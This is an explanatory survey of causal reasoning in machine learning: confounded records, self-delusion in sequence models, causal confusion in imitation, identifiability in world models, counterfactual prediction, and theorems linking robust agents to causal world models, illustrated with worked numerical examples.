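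## Predictors that treat their own actions as evidence

Many AI systems learn from records of other people's decisions, rather than from experiments in which the researcher decides what to change. A program might learn to predict the next event in hospital files, driving logs or text, and its users might then let it choose the next action. If the people in the records acted on information that the program lacks, their actions, unlike the program's own, are evidence about that information.

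### Doctors who can see how ill a patient is

Suppose half of the patients with some illness have a severe form. Doctors can see which patients these are, but the files do not record it. The drug helps both groups, and doctors mostly give it to the sicker one:

| | Share who get the drug | Death rate with the drug | Death rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Mild | 10% | 10% | 20% |

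Of the patients who got the drug, 90% were severe cases. Of those who did not, 10% were. The files therefore show

P(death | drug) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37

P(death | no drug) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

If someone else decided who got the drug, without regard to severity, half of each group would be severe cases:

P(death | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

P(death | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

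The drug lowers the risk of death by 15 percentage points, but a predictor trained on the files correctly learns that death is 13 points more common after the drug. Training it on more files would not change this. A hospital that always chose the option with the lower predicted death rate would withhold the drug from everyone, and the overall death rate would rise from 30.5% to 40%.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes the same problem in medical records where doctors relied on early warning signs or clinical intuition that nobody wrote down. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) mentions a dangerous case in which doctors often withdraw treatment when a patient moves to comfort care, and a policy learned from the records may copy the withdrawal without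 taking the reason into account.

### The prize and the frog

A system can make a similar mistake about its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, consider a model that has learned to predict sequences of actions and observations, and that acts by sampling from its own predictions. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. The training data come from an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. The model then has to play without being told where the prize is:

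1. The expert opened each box half of the time, so the model picks one at random. Suppose it picks box 1.
2. The model adds this choice to its history and updates its probabilities as usual. In the training data, box 1 was open only when it contained the prize, so the probability that the prize is in box 1 rises from 1/2 to 1.
3. The model now predicts the prize with certainty. It would have done the same after picking box 2, and half of the time it finds the frog.

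Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. Their correction is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the action and o the observation that follows. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The second leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen a. The model can then learn from what happens after its action, but not from the action itself. Before opening the box, it correctly gives the prize a probability of 1/2.

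The correction requires knowing the causal structure. Suppose a host always puts the prize in whichever box the player has chosen. The records would look the same, but choosing box 1 would cause the host to put the prize there, and the uncorrected prediction would be right.

### Failures that increase confidence

The arithmetic in the box game is the same as in the doctor example. But Ortega and colleagues treat self-delusion as a separate problem from confounded records, and another of their examples shows the difference. In it, the model has every mechanism right and errs only in how it updates.

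A player repeatedly chooses among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model knows which is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model counts its own choice of a machine as an expert's choice, the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay should divide those odds by 3, so the two updates together double the odds each time the model chooses the machine and it fails to pay.

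Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. With ordinary updating, two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine. One run chose machine 3 in 19 rounds, although it paid out only five times. The payouts alone give odds of about 20,000 to 1 against machine 3 compared with the best machine, which this run never tried. Counting the 19 choices as evidence changes the odds to about 31 billion to 1 in favour of machine 3. With the correction, all three runs mostly chose the best machine by the end.

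For a language model, the words it has written are actions and the user's words are observations. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. In ordinary text, someone who wrote that would probably have seen the menu, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that cheeseburgers are on it. The effect is small if the rest of the conversation already settles the matter, for example because the user has pasted in the menu. Retraining on generated text can reinforce the same errors.

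Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train a model to make the correction automatically. At each step, the model predicts the expert's action and then acts. An expert who knows the hidden facts reveals what they would have done, and training makes the model more likely to predict that action. But the history continues from the model's action rather than the expert's.

This requires an expert who is available during training, and recordings cannot replace one. If the model opens box 1 where the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording does not show what was in box 1. Another recording in which the expert did open box 1 cannot supply the missing outcome, because the prize was in a different place in that recording. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem and said any solution would need assumptions about the hidden variable.

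### Braking because the brake light is on

An imitator can also fail because it has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The video shows a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well but is useless on the road, where the light comes on only after braking has begun. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to brake in response to pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

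Tests on recorded data hide this problem. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver starts or stops braking 20 times. A policy that repeats the previous action is right in 98% of frames, but if it drives a car that starts with the brakes off, the car will never brake.

De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, this reduced the network's errors on new recordings of the expert but lowered its score when it played the game. They also cite a driving study in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that did not, yet had nearly twice as many collisions.

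As a remedy, they first train one network with random subsets of its inputs blanked out, so that it contains a policy for every possible set of causes. They then find the right set by running some of these policies or by asking an expert about situations where the policies' actions differ.

Later work has mostly treated particular versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that repeat the previous action. The misleading input is known in advance, so the paper's method can learn from recordings alone. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use experiments on a system's starting state to decide which inputs to remove. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes an input that influences the expert.

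*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes causal confusion as a continuing hazard. Its examples include driving policies that learn from the car's speed that a stopped car stays stopped, and robot models that base their actions on the camera's viewpoint instead of their instructions. The only general fix has been to ask an expert during operation, which is expensive. Otherwise, each version of the problem has needed its own fix.

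Guo and colleagues also cite a paper that rejects the causal explanation and attributes the problem to feedback, meaning that a policy's own actions lead it into situations unlike those in the recordings. The two explanations are hard to separate because relying on the brake light does no harm until the policy's own braking controls the light.

### Learning to act from confounded records

*Offline reinforcement learning* is the problem of finding, from existing records alone, the actions that earn the most reward. If the people or systems that chose the recorded actions had relevant information that the records lack, the reward from a new policy is generally not identifiable. Several recent methods add assumptions that narrow down the answer.

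One approach uses *proxies*, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one. Suppose hospital files record a symptom found in 80% of severe cases and 30% of mild cases. If 75% of treated patients have the symptom, then 90% of them must be severe cases, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The calculation would be impossible if the symptom were equally common in severe and mild cases.

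Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use a patient's successive recorded states as proxies and don't need to know such percentages beforehand. They assume that certain probability matrices are invertible, which roughly means that different hidden conditions leave distinguishable traces. The hidden condition must also carry over from one step to the next.

They tested the method on simulated intensive-care patients with a hidden high or low risk. The resulting policy earned about 1.4% more than one from a model that ignored the problem. The method corrects only the predicted rewards, so its predictions of a patient's next state still reflect which patients the doctors chose to treat. The simulation also has eight combinations of health and risk but only four recorded states, so one of the matrices is not square. That matrix cannot be inverted, so the theorem does not strictly cover this example.

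*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) derives an upper bound on the reward a policy could earn, assuming only that the largest possible reward is known and that every action had some chance of being chosen in every situation. The bound is much like the earlier ones that made no causal assumptions. In the doctor example, the same reasoning limits the survival rate to at most 81.5% if everyone got the drug and 88% if nobody did. The true rates are 75% and 60%, so both bounds are correct, but they wrongly rank giving the drug to nobody above giving it to everyone.

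Juliani and colleagues therefore do not use the bounds to make the final choice. Their simulated robots still learn by trial and error, and receive a bonus for moving to states with higher bounds. The bonus does not change which policy is best. In 18 tasks where the learner lacked some of the sensor readings, the average score was 1.29 times that of the same learner without bonuses. A learner with memory had a higher average (1.93) but a lower median (0.89 against 1.09), because it did very well on a few tasks and badly on many. The proof that the bounds are valid covers the exact equation, but the version for continuous movements approximates parts of it.

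Liao and colleagues combine records from two places to choose actions in a third. Suppose a new hospital has no records. Patients at hospital 1 respond to treatment as the new hospital's patients would, but arrive with different blood pressures. Hospital 2's patients match the new hospital's in blood pressure on arrival but respond differently to treatment. The method learns the response from hospital 1 and averages it over the blood pressures at hospital 2.

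Removing the confounding at hospital 1 requires valid instruments that are informative enough to determine the response. The researcher also has to know which mechanism each hospital shares with the new one. In simulations that satisfied these assumptions, the error in the estimated effects fell from about 1.7 with 250 cases per source to 0.085 with 16,000. Without the instruments, the error stopped falling at about 0.30.

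### Learning from other people's experiments

The expert in the box game and the doctors all knew something the learner did not, but other records come from people without that advantage. If the people in the training data had opened boxes at random, half of them would have found frogs, and the ordinary prediction of a 1/2 chance of a prize would be correct. If 20% had known where the prize was and the rest had chosen at random, the predicted chance would be 60%.

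Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) build on this point in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. A passively trained learner does not choose its data, but the data may still describe interventions. A learner that reads the results of an experiment gets interventional data, even though someone else carried out the experiment.

A language model might read hospital files and the report of a randomised trial of the same drug. It could then predict text correctly by giving a death rate of 37% when a doctor chose the drug and 25% when a lottery assigned it. To choose treatments well, the model would have to treat its own choice of the drug like assignment by lottery, and predict 25%.

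A passive learner can also learn to experiment. Lampinen and colleagues consider recordings of an expert who first intervenes on every variable in an unfamiliar system and then uses the results to reach a goal. A learner that copies these interventions in a new system will produce the data it needs to reach a goal there. Self-delusion does not arise here, because the expert's choices depend only on the goal and on results that are also in the recording.

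They tested this on systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal graph changed in every episode. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In one test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The learner had to discover this by experimenting, since observing the new system was not enough, and it earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched rules based on correlations or on repeating the intervention that had worked best so far.

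Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. The task was to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of the three properties. Chinchilla could still solve new cases where the third property determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

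Explanations also helped in a test where the training data did not show which property to choose by. During training, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once. Learners that also had to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when no single object differed in all three properties.

These results are evidence against the claim that language models can only recite causal facts from their training data, but the systems were small, had no causal loops, and allowed few experiments. Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that confounding is harmless for passive learners, and they expect further training through interaction to make causal strategies more reliable. Many language models now receive such training, so their abilities are not evidence of what passive learning alone can achieve.

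Chinchilla is also an early model by the standards of 2026, and it was tested on how to experiment, not on predicting an effect without an experiment. A model that correctly predicts what a well-known drug does may be repeating a published trial. Testing whether it can infer effects requires a system whose results are not in its training data.

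## World models and the actions missing from their training data

A predictor trained on hospital files can misjudge a drug because the doctors saw something the files left out. Even when nothing is hidden, recordings can fail to show what actions do if whoever was acting nearly always did the same thing in the same situation.

This is a problem for world models, which are learned predictors of how an environment evolves. A planner uses a world model to predict the results of several possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted result. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) gives conditions under which such a prediction equals the result of setting the action from outside. One condition is that no unmeasured factor influences both the action and its outcome. Another is *positivity*, or action coverage, which requires every action to have some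 chance of occurring in every state. Whether positivity holds depends on the *behaviour policy*, the rule that chose the actions in the training data.

### Three models of steering

Let z be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, and let a be the steering correction. The next position is

z′ = Az + Ba

In reality A = 1 and B = 1, so a correction of −1 moves the car one metre back. The recorded driver always corrects half of the error, so a = Kz with K = −0.5. Substituting this gives z′ = (A + BK)z = 0.5z. The recordings therefore determine only A + BK, and infinitely many pairs (A, B) fit them perfectly. Three of them make these predictions for a car one metre off centre:

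| Model | a = −0.5 (recorded) | a = −1 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model: A = 1, B = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Steering does nothing: A = 0.5, B = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steering works backwards: A = 0, B = −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A planner that used the backwards model to reach the centre would leave the wheel alone, and the car would stay a metre off.

More recordings of this driver would not help. The wheel moves constantly, but only variation in steering within the same state is informative. In *Two Actions from One State*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that in a locally linear model, the information about an action's effect is proportional to the number of observations times the variance of the action at a fixed state. If a driver's deviations from habit become a tenth as large, learning B equally well takes 100 times as much data.

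### When recordings identify the dynamics

A camera records images, not z, so a world model usually has to learn the state as well as the dynamics. Many recent models use a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor computes the next list from the current one and the action. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove that training such a model can recover both the state and the effects of actions, under these assumptions:

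- The next state is z′ = Az + Ba plus independent Gaussian noise.
- States and actions are jointly Gaussian. Each coordinate of the state has variance 1, the coordinates are independent, and this distribution does not change over time.
- Each image determines the state exactly, through an unknown function that may be nonlinear.
- The encoder's output has the same standard Gaussian distribution as the state, and the predictor is continuous and flexible enough to make the best possible prediction.

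Two margins must also be positive. The *transition margin* ρ is the smallest variance of the action in any direction, given the state. It is zero for the driver who always corrects exactly half of the error.

The *representation margin* γ concerns the encoder. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. Then

γ = (smallest eigenvalue of R) − (largest eigenvalue of R)²

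Each eigenvalue is the share of the variance in one direction that can be predicted. Suppose the shares are 90% and 50%. The square of the first coordinate is then 81% predictable, so γ = 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31, and minimising prediction error could favour nonlinear features of the first coordinate over the second coordinate. With shares of 80% and 70%, γ = 0.7 − 0.64 = 0.06, and every true coordinate is easier to predict than any nonlinear feature.

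If both margins are positive, any encoder and predictor that minimise the expected error recover the state, up to a rotation or reflection, and correctly predict the average result of every action. A positive γ is sufficient but may not be necessary. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the errors changed smoothly as γ passed through zero.

Real training does not reach the exact minimum, and when actions barely vary, a small remaining prediction error can leave a large error in B. Suppose the driver adds random deviations with variance σ² to the usual correction. If a model's B is wrong by d, but its A is off by the amount that keeps A + BK correct, its extra squared error on the recordings is d²σ². If the deviations had variance 1, the extra squared error would be d², which is 1/σ² times as large.

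Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. For any extra training error δ, some model has that error on the recorded actions but an error of δ/ρ when the actions vary by one unit in every direction. If σ = 0.1, the second error is 100 times the first. The proof does not show that training will find such a model, but in their simulations, models trained without action variation predicted the results of recorded actions accurately and those of other actions badly. Planners using these models often ended far from the predicted position, and this error nearly disappeared when the training actions varied enough. The theorem assumes unlimited data and does not cover nonlinear dynamics or partly hidden states.

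A model's uncertainty estimates can also depend on the behaviour policy. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested a fixed world model on 192 steps recorded from a robot arm. They calibrated prediction ranges to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. When the calibration steps were mostly small arm movements and the test steps were mostly large ones, the ranges contained it only 55.0% of the time. Giving more weight to the calibration steps that resembled the test steps raised this to about 91%. But reweighting works only if the recordings contain some actions of the new kind.

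### Was it the planner or the world model?

When a plan fails, engineers need to know whether to improve the planner or the world model. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the planner's share of the loss as the loss that would remain with a perfect world model. The rest is the world model's share, which can be negative because an error in the model sometimes helps a limited planner. The paper proves that these shares cannot always be determined from recordings of the system in use.

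The proof uses a two-step problem with three actions. The problem can be pictured as a robot that chooses one of three doors and then earns 1 point if it is outside the room. Its world model predicts that no door leads out. Its planner compares only the left and middle doors, and chooses the left one if they tie. In reality, the left door is locked, the right door is open, and the middle door opens with probability p.

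The robot always tries the left door and earns nothing. With a perfect world model, the planner would choose the middle door and earn p on average, so the world model accounts for p of the loss. The right door would earn 1, but the planner never considers it, so the planner accounts for the remaining 1 − p.

The recordings are the same for every p, since the robot never tries the middle door. Even engineers who can inspect the planner and the world model can do no better than assign half of the loss to each, which may be wrong by half a point. Checking the world model against the recordings would not help, because its prediction for the left door is correct. The result also holds for planners that estimate the value of each action from a limited number of simulated attempts.

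Engineers could solve the problem by trying the middle door repeatedly to estimate p. In general, they can compare three systems: the original one, the same planner with an accurate world model, and a policy known to be nearly optimal. If scores range from 0 to 1, a bound from Zhu and colleagues implies that 1,000 runs of each system are enough to estimate the world model's and the planner's shares of the lost score to within about 0.1, with 95% confidence. The estimate of the planner's share is also off by however much the nearly optimal policy falls short of optimal. Zhu and colleagues also built 400 pairs of simulated worlds in which the recordings were identical but one untried action had different results. Attribution was correct in 50.25% of cases without targeted tests and in every case with them.

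An accurate world model is often unavailable, so Zhu and colleagues also propose a rule that does not require assigning blame. The system replaces its usual action with one the world model suggests only if the predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the error in comparing the two actions. Otherwise, it gathers more evidence about the suggestion. Measuring the model's overall accuracy would not be enough, because a tiny error can reverse a close choice, while a large one may not affect the decision. In small simulated worlds, the rule reduced harmful uses of the world model from 5.10% to 0.30% of requests. The evidence needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so confirming an advantage half as large takes about four times as many tests.

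### Running two actions from the same state

Researchers can use a simulator to test directly whether a world model responds to actions. They save the simulator's complete state, run it from that state once with the recorded command and once with a different one, and compare the results. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (Subramanian, 2026) applied this *simulator-fork* test to JEPA models of a soft object pushed around in two dimensions.

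Subramanian first checked whether the images showed the effects of the commands. In 41.5% of 3,000 pairs, the next images were identical although the object's particles had moved differently. The median difference in position was less than a thousandth of a pixel. No model could distinguish those outcomes from the images alone, so a weak response to such commands is not evidence of a fault in the predictor.

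The predictors also barely responded to the command when its effects were visible. Among the 579 pairs with the clearest differences, changing the command changed the predicted encoding of the next image far less than it changed the actual encoding. The median ratio of predicted to actual change, in squared distance, was 0.0051 in one training run and 0.0217 in another. The predictors could respond to other inputs. When Subramanian instead altered the encoded current state by an amount matched to the actual change, the predictions changed 190 and 53 times as much in the two runs as when the command changed.

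The simulator drew new commands every three images, so poor action coverage is not the obvious explanation. The commands may have had so little effect that using them barely reduced the prediction error during training. In four training runs, supplying the wrong command when commands changed altered the prediction error by less than 0.04%. Strong damping made the effects of commands fade quickly, so the result may not apply to other systems. Subramanian did not test planning or whether the model's small responses to commands were in the right direction.

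The training objective can also let a model ignore actions. In *UWM-JEPA*, Radha and Goktas (2026) trained a model whose dynamics contain one term that depends on the action and another that does not. When they used the usual JEPA target, an encoding of the recorded future, the action term shrank to about 3% the size of the other. They explain that the recorded future already contains the action's effect, so the model could match the target without using the action as an input. When they instead sampled new action sequences and simulated the resulting futures, the two terms became about equal in size.

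They then tested whether the retrained model could predict the direction of a hidden velocity five steps ahead. It was right 77% of the time when given the correct actions and 64% when given wrong ones. A more conventional recurrent network, trained on the same kind of simulated targets, always gave the same answer, so it scored 53% whatever the actions. Better targets alone therefore don't teach every architecture to use the actions.

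Wu and colleagues use forks for training instead of testing. For the car one metre off centre, commands of −1 and 0 lead to positions 0 and 1. The difference between these positions equals B times the difference between the commands, whatever A is. Forks therefore identify the effects of only the kinds of commands they vary. Their model, Fork-JEPA, learns to predict both the recorded outcomes and the differences between outcomes. Training still requires the recorded outcomes, because an error that shifts both predictions equally would leave their difference unchanged but could make the planner choose the wrong action.

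Wu and colleagues score how well the predicted differences reveal the true ones. A perfect score is 1, and a constant guess scores about 0. In a navigation task, the score rose from −0.10 with ordinary training to 0.69 with Fork-JEPA. It rose from 0.08 to 0.30 in an object-pushing task, but reached only 0.06 in a task that involved moving a cube with a robot arm. Planning success rose from 86% to 100% in the navigation task, from 92% to 94% in the pushing task, and from 66% to 80% in the cube task. Part of these gains came from another training component, which helps the encoder retain information about earlier states. In the navigation task, training with that component alone gave 100% success, while training with forks alone gave 88%.

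A fourth test isolates the value of the forks more clearly. The same command had different effects in four hidden zones, and the planner had to move from one zone to another. Adding 60% more ordinary recordings raised the planner's success rate from 35% to 38%, while adding forks equivalent to about 0.5% of the recordings raised it to 48%.

A real robot cannot return to exactly the same state. When Wu and colleagues added errors to the starting states in the four-zone test, planning success stayed within 7% of its level when states were restored exactly, but the predicted effects of actions became much less accurate.

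### Actions inferred from video

Most video does not record commands. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes passive observations, such as ordinary video, from trajectories labelled with actions. Researchers can use labelled trajectories to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers an action from the change it accompanied. If there are no labels, they can train a model to assign its own codes, called *latent actions*, to the changes between frames. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes latent actions as a link between passive video and control.

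A code for "the car moves left" could stand for steering, a gust of wind or a slope in the road. If it mixes these causes, a planner that selects the code treats the wind as something the car can control. Passive recordings alone are not enough to separate the causes, so Kim concludes that the model needs another constraint, such as recordings labelled with actions, experiments on objects, or causal assumptions.

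Even labelled recordings may be too uniform to connect the codes to real commands. Suppose all the labels come from the driver who corrects half the error. For a car one metre off centre, the code for "moves half a metre towards the centre" always appears with a = −0.5. These labels do not show whether steering works normally, does nothing or works backwards. One test in Kim's survey can expose this problem by replacing the action with one left out of training and checking the prediction against the actual result.

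### The same event under a different action

After an action goes badly, people often want to know whether another would have gone better in the same circumstances. The two-coin example showed that even unlimited experiments may not answer such a counterfactual question. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that this limit applies to world models, using two models and a number U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first action produces U in both models, while the second produces U in model A and 1 − U in model B, so the models predict the same distribution for each action. If the first action produced 0.9, the second would have produced 0.9 according to model A and 0.1 according to model B.

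Generative models also have this problem. Such a model might compute each outcome from the state, the action and a random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To predict what would have happened under a different action, an analyst could find the u that explains the observed outcome and reuse it with the other action. But if we replace u with 1 − u for the second action only, the predicted distribution of outcomes for each action stays the same while the counterfactual answers change. We cannot determine which version is correct by training on recorded outcomes.

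An assumption about physics makes an approximate answer possible. Let μ(z, a) be the average next state that the world model predicts after action a. *Counterfactual World Models* estimates the result of another action a′ as

observed outcome + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)

Suppose the car is one metre off centre and the driver corrects by 0.5 metres. An accurate model predicts that the car will end up 0.5 metres off centre, but a gust of wind leaves it 0.7 metres off. For a correction of 1 metre, the model predicts 0, so we estimate that with the same gust the car would have ended up 0.7 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.2 metres off centre.

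This is exact if the effects of the action and the disturbance add up. It is approximately right over short periods if they act as separate forces and the system changes smoothly. The wind then alters the effect of steering only through the small change it has already made to the car's state, and steering alters the effect of the wind in the same way. The error, as a share of the variance due to the disturbance, is at most proportional to the square of the time step. The paper proves that no method with the same information can improve on this rate in general.

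The researchers tested the method on images from four physics simulators. The world models alone explained 38–46% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes, such as positions and joint angles. With the correction, they explained 86–96%. For these results, the researchers applied the correction to physical quantities, which required some images labelled with those quantities. Applying it directly to the image encodings gave 73–94%. In a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, the method reached 90–94%, but only with 16 times as much training data.

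The method also searched, after each event, for an action that would have reached a goal, and succeeded in 35–69% of events. A planner that used the true simulator but not the observed outcome succeeded in 14–23%, because it could not infer which disturbance had occurred.

The correction can fail when a disturbance changes the strength of the action. Suppose faulty steering delivers either 60% or 140% of the driver's correction, with equal probability. The average predictions are the same as before. If the driver corrects by 0.5 metres and the car ends at 0.7, the steering must have delivered 60%. A correction of 1 metre would therefore have left the car at 0.4, but the formula still gives 0.2. Sudden contacts, such as hitting a kerb, and encodings that give similar values to different physical states can also cause errors.

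The method also needs accurate predictions for both actions. The difference μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a) can be wrong if the recordings never show the alternative action in similar states, or if the people who chose the actions had information that the model lacks.

Ordinary recordings can reveal some of these failures. With the faulty steering, outcomes are twice as spread out after a correction of 1 metre as after a correction of 0.5 metres. If the effects of the action and the disturbance simply added up, the spread would be the same for both corrections. But the method can also fail when the spreads are equal. In the example with U and 1 − U, its average squared error is four times that of ignoring the observed outcome. To confirm that the method is accurate, researchers need a simulator, repeated trials under the same disturbance, or knowledge of how the disturbance enters the system.

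## Whether adaptable agents must have learned causal structure

An AI system can fit its training data perfectly and still choose badly once conditions change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, studied agents that keep choosing well under many different changes. They proved that an observer who knows how such an agent chooses after each change can work out the causal graph and probabilities of its environment.

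### The premises

The theorem uses a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph in which one variable is a decision that the agent sets and another is a utility that scores the result. The observer knows how the utility depends on its direct causes.

For example, suppose a program gives each worker either a demanding task or an easy one every morning. The demanding task earns 3 points if the worker slept well and nothing otherwise, while the easy task always earns 1. The demanding task is therefore better when more than a third of workers slept well. Exercise may influence sleep, but the program takes neither as input.

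The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- **Shifts.** The agent copes with every *local intervention* on the environment and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value, adding a constant, or swapping yes and no. The shifts include changes to variables the agent cannot see.
- **Regret.** After each shift, the agent's average utility is at most δ below the best possible.
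- **Relevance.** No single policy is best in every environment. Otherwise the agent could use that policy everywhere and learn nothing.
- **No mediation.** The decision does not influence any environment variable that affects the utility. This morning's task cannot change how well someone slept last night.

If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly. If δ is small, the errors in the probabilities grow roughly in proportion to it. The recovered graph may then miss weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

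The theorem has exceptions of measure zero. For example, if a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and the best decision depends only on its average, the agent's choices carry no information about that variable.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can choose nearly optimally after any shift it knows about.

### Finding probabilities from switch points

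Let p be the share of workers who would sleep well if everyone exercised. For the original exercise table, p is 0.8 in the forward model, where exercise influences sleep, and 0.5 in the reverse and common-cause models.

Suppose everyone exercises, but noise keeps some randomly chosen workers awake. If a share q of workers is not disturbed, a share qp sleeps well, and the demanding task earns 3qp on average. As q rises from 0 to 1, an optimal program switches from the easy task to the demanding one when 3qp = 1. An observer who sees the switch at q = 0.42 can calculate p = 1/(3 × 0.42), or about 0.8. A switch at q = 0.67 would mean p is about 0.5.

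The observer then repeats the test with nobody exercising. In the forward model, only 20% sleep well, so the program chooses the easy task even without noise. The observer therefore considers shifts that guarantee good sleep to a random share 1 − q of workers. The share of good sleepers is then 1 − 0.8q, and the program switches to the easy task when q passes 0.83. From this switching point, the observer can calculate the 20%. Since 80% and 20% differ, exercise must influence sleep. The observer has used only the payoffs, the shifts and the program's choices, with no data on exercise or sleep.

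The general proof starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards. To test whether one variable directly causes another, the observer changes the first while interventions hold the others fixed. In the reverse model, exercise does not influence the utility, so the theorem does not cover the arrow from sleep to exercise. In the common-cause model, the program would also have to adapt to shifts in the hidden variable, and the observer could learn from its choices how that variable influences sleep.

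The observer's estimate of p is less precise when the program is imperfect. If the program may lose up to 0.1 points on average, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.375 and q = 0.458, so the observer's estimate of p would lie between 0.73 and 0.89.

Richens and Everitt tested this method on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes/no decision and two hidden yes/no variables, one of which influenced the other. They expressed the regret bound as a share of the difference in average utility between the two decisions before any shift. With a bound of 30%, the method found the right direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. They calculated the agents' decisions from the true model rather than training the agents. They chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the bound, and otherwise took the better one. The experiment therefore tests how well an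 observer can recover the graph, not whether trained systems become this adaptable.

### Why this does not contradict the hierarchy theorem

The hierarchy theorem implies that observations almost never determine the effects of all interventions. The new theorem is compatible with this because a list of the best decisions after many interventions already contains information about their effects.

Suppose everyone exercises and noise keeps half of the workers awake. The forward model predicts that 40% sleep well, which makes the demanding task better, while the reverse model predicts 25%, which makes the easy task better. The exercise survey can't distinguish the two models, so a program trained only on that survey isn't guaranteed to choose the better task.

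The theorem thus describes what an agent's success at adapting implies, but not how to achieve that success. Richens and Everitt stress that rewarding an agent for adapting does not help if its training data and assumptions leave the causal model undetermined.

Even incomplete data from the new environment can supply the missing causal information. Suppose a diagnostic program has learned how a disease and a symptom are correlated, and then receives records that cover only the symptom, from a place where something has made the disease more common. The symptom will also be more common there if the disease causes it, but its frequency will be unchanged if it causes the disease.

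### How demanding the premises are

The theorem assumes a policy for each shift and places no condition on how the agent arrived at it. Suppose the scheduling program tries both tasks in every new workplace and keeps whichever earns more. After this trial period, it would satisfy the regret bound without ever representing exercise. An observer could still recover the causal graph from the program's final choices, but the information would have come from the trials.

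The conclusion about the agent itself is stronger if the agent is told what has changed and must choose well immediately. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows this but cannot experiment on the patients. To decide well there and after every other such change, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

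Even then, "has learned a causal model" means only that the agent's policy contains enough information to answer the questions that can be answered from the model. The agent need not store a graph or reason with one.

The required family of shifts is also very large. Suppose the program copes only with changes in how many workers exercise. In the forward model, it switches to the demanding task when 22% of workers exercise. This switching point proves that exercise affects sleep, but not by how much. It would be the same if 20% of workers slept well without exercise and 80% with it, or if the rates were 25% and 62.5%. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer shifts to reveal part of the causal model, but do not prove how much. Their family of shifts also excludes some changes, such as new selection biases.

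The assumption that a decision does not affect the environment suits prediction and classification but rules out most control problems. A self-driving car that changes lanes, for example, affects other drivers. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that adaptable agents must have learned a causal model even when their decisions affect the environment. They also apply the result to sequences of decisions in partly hidden environments, and give conditions under which one adaptable agent provides enough information to work out the best policies for the other agents around it.

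A shorter paper by the same researchers, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), describes an algorithm for recovering the graph. The algorithm requires optimal policies, and the observer must already know the decision's causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. It does not recover the probabilities for the variables the decision directly affects.

### Agents that pursue many goals in one environment

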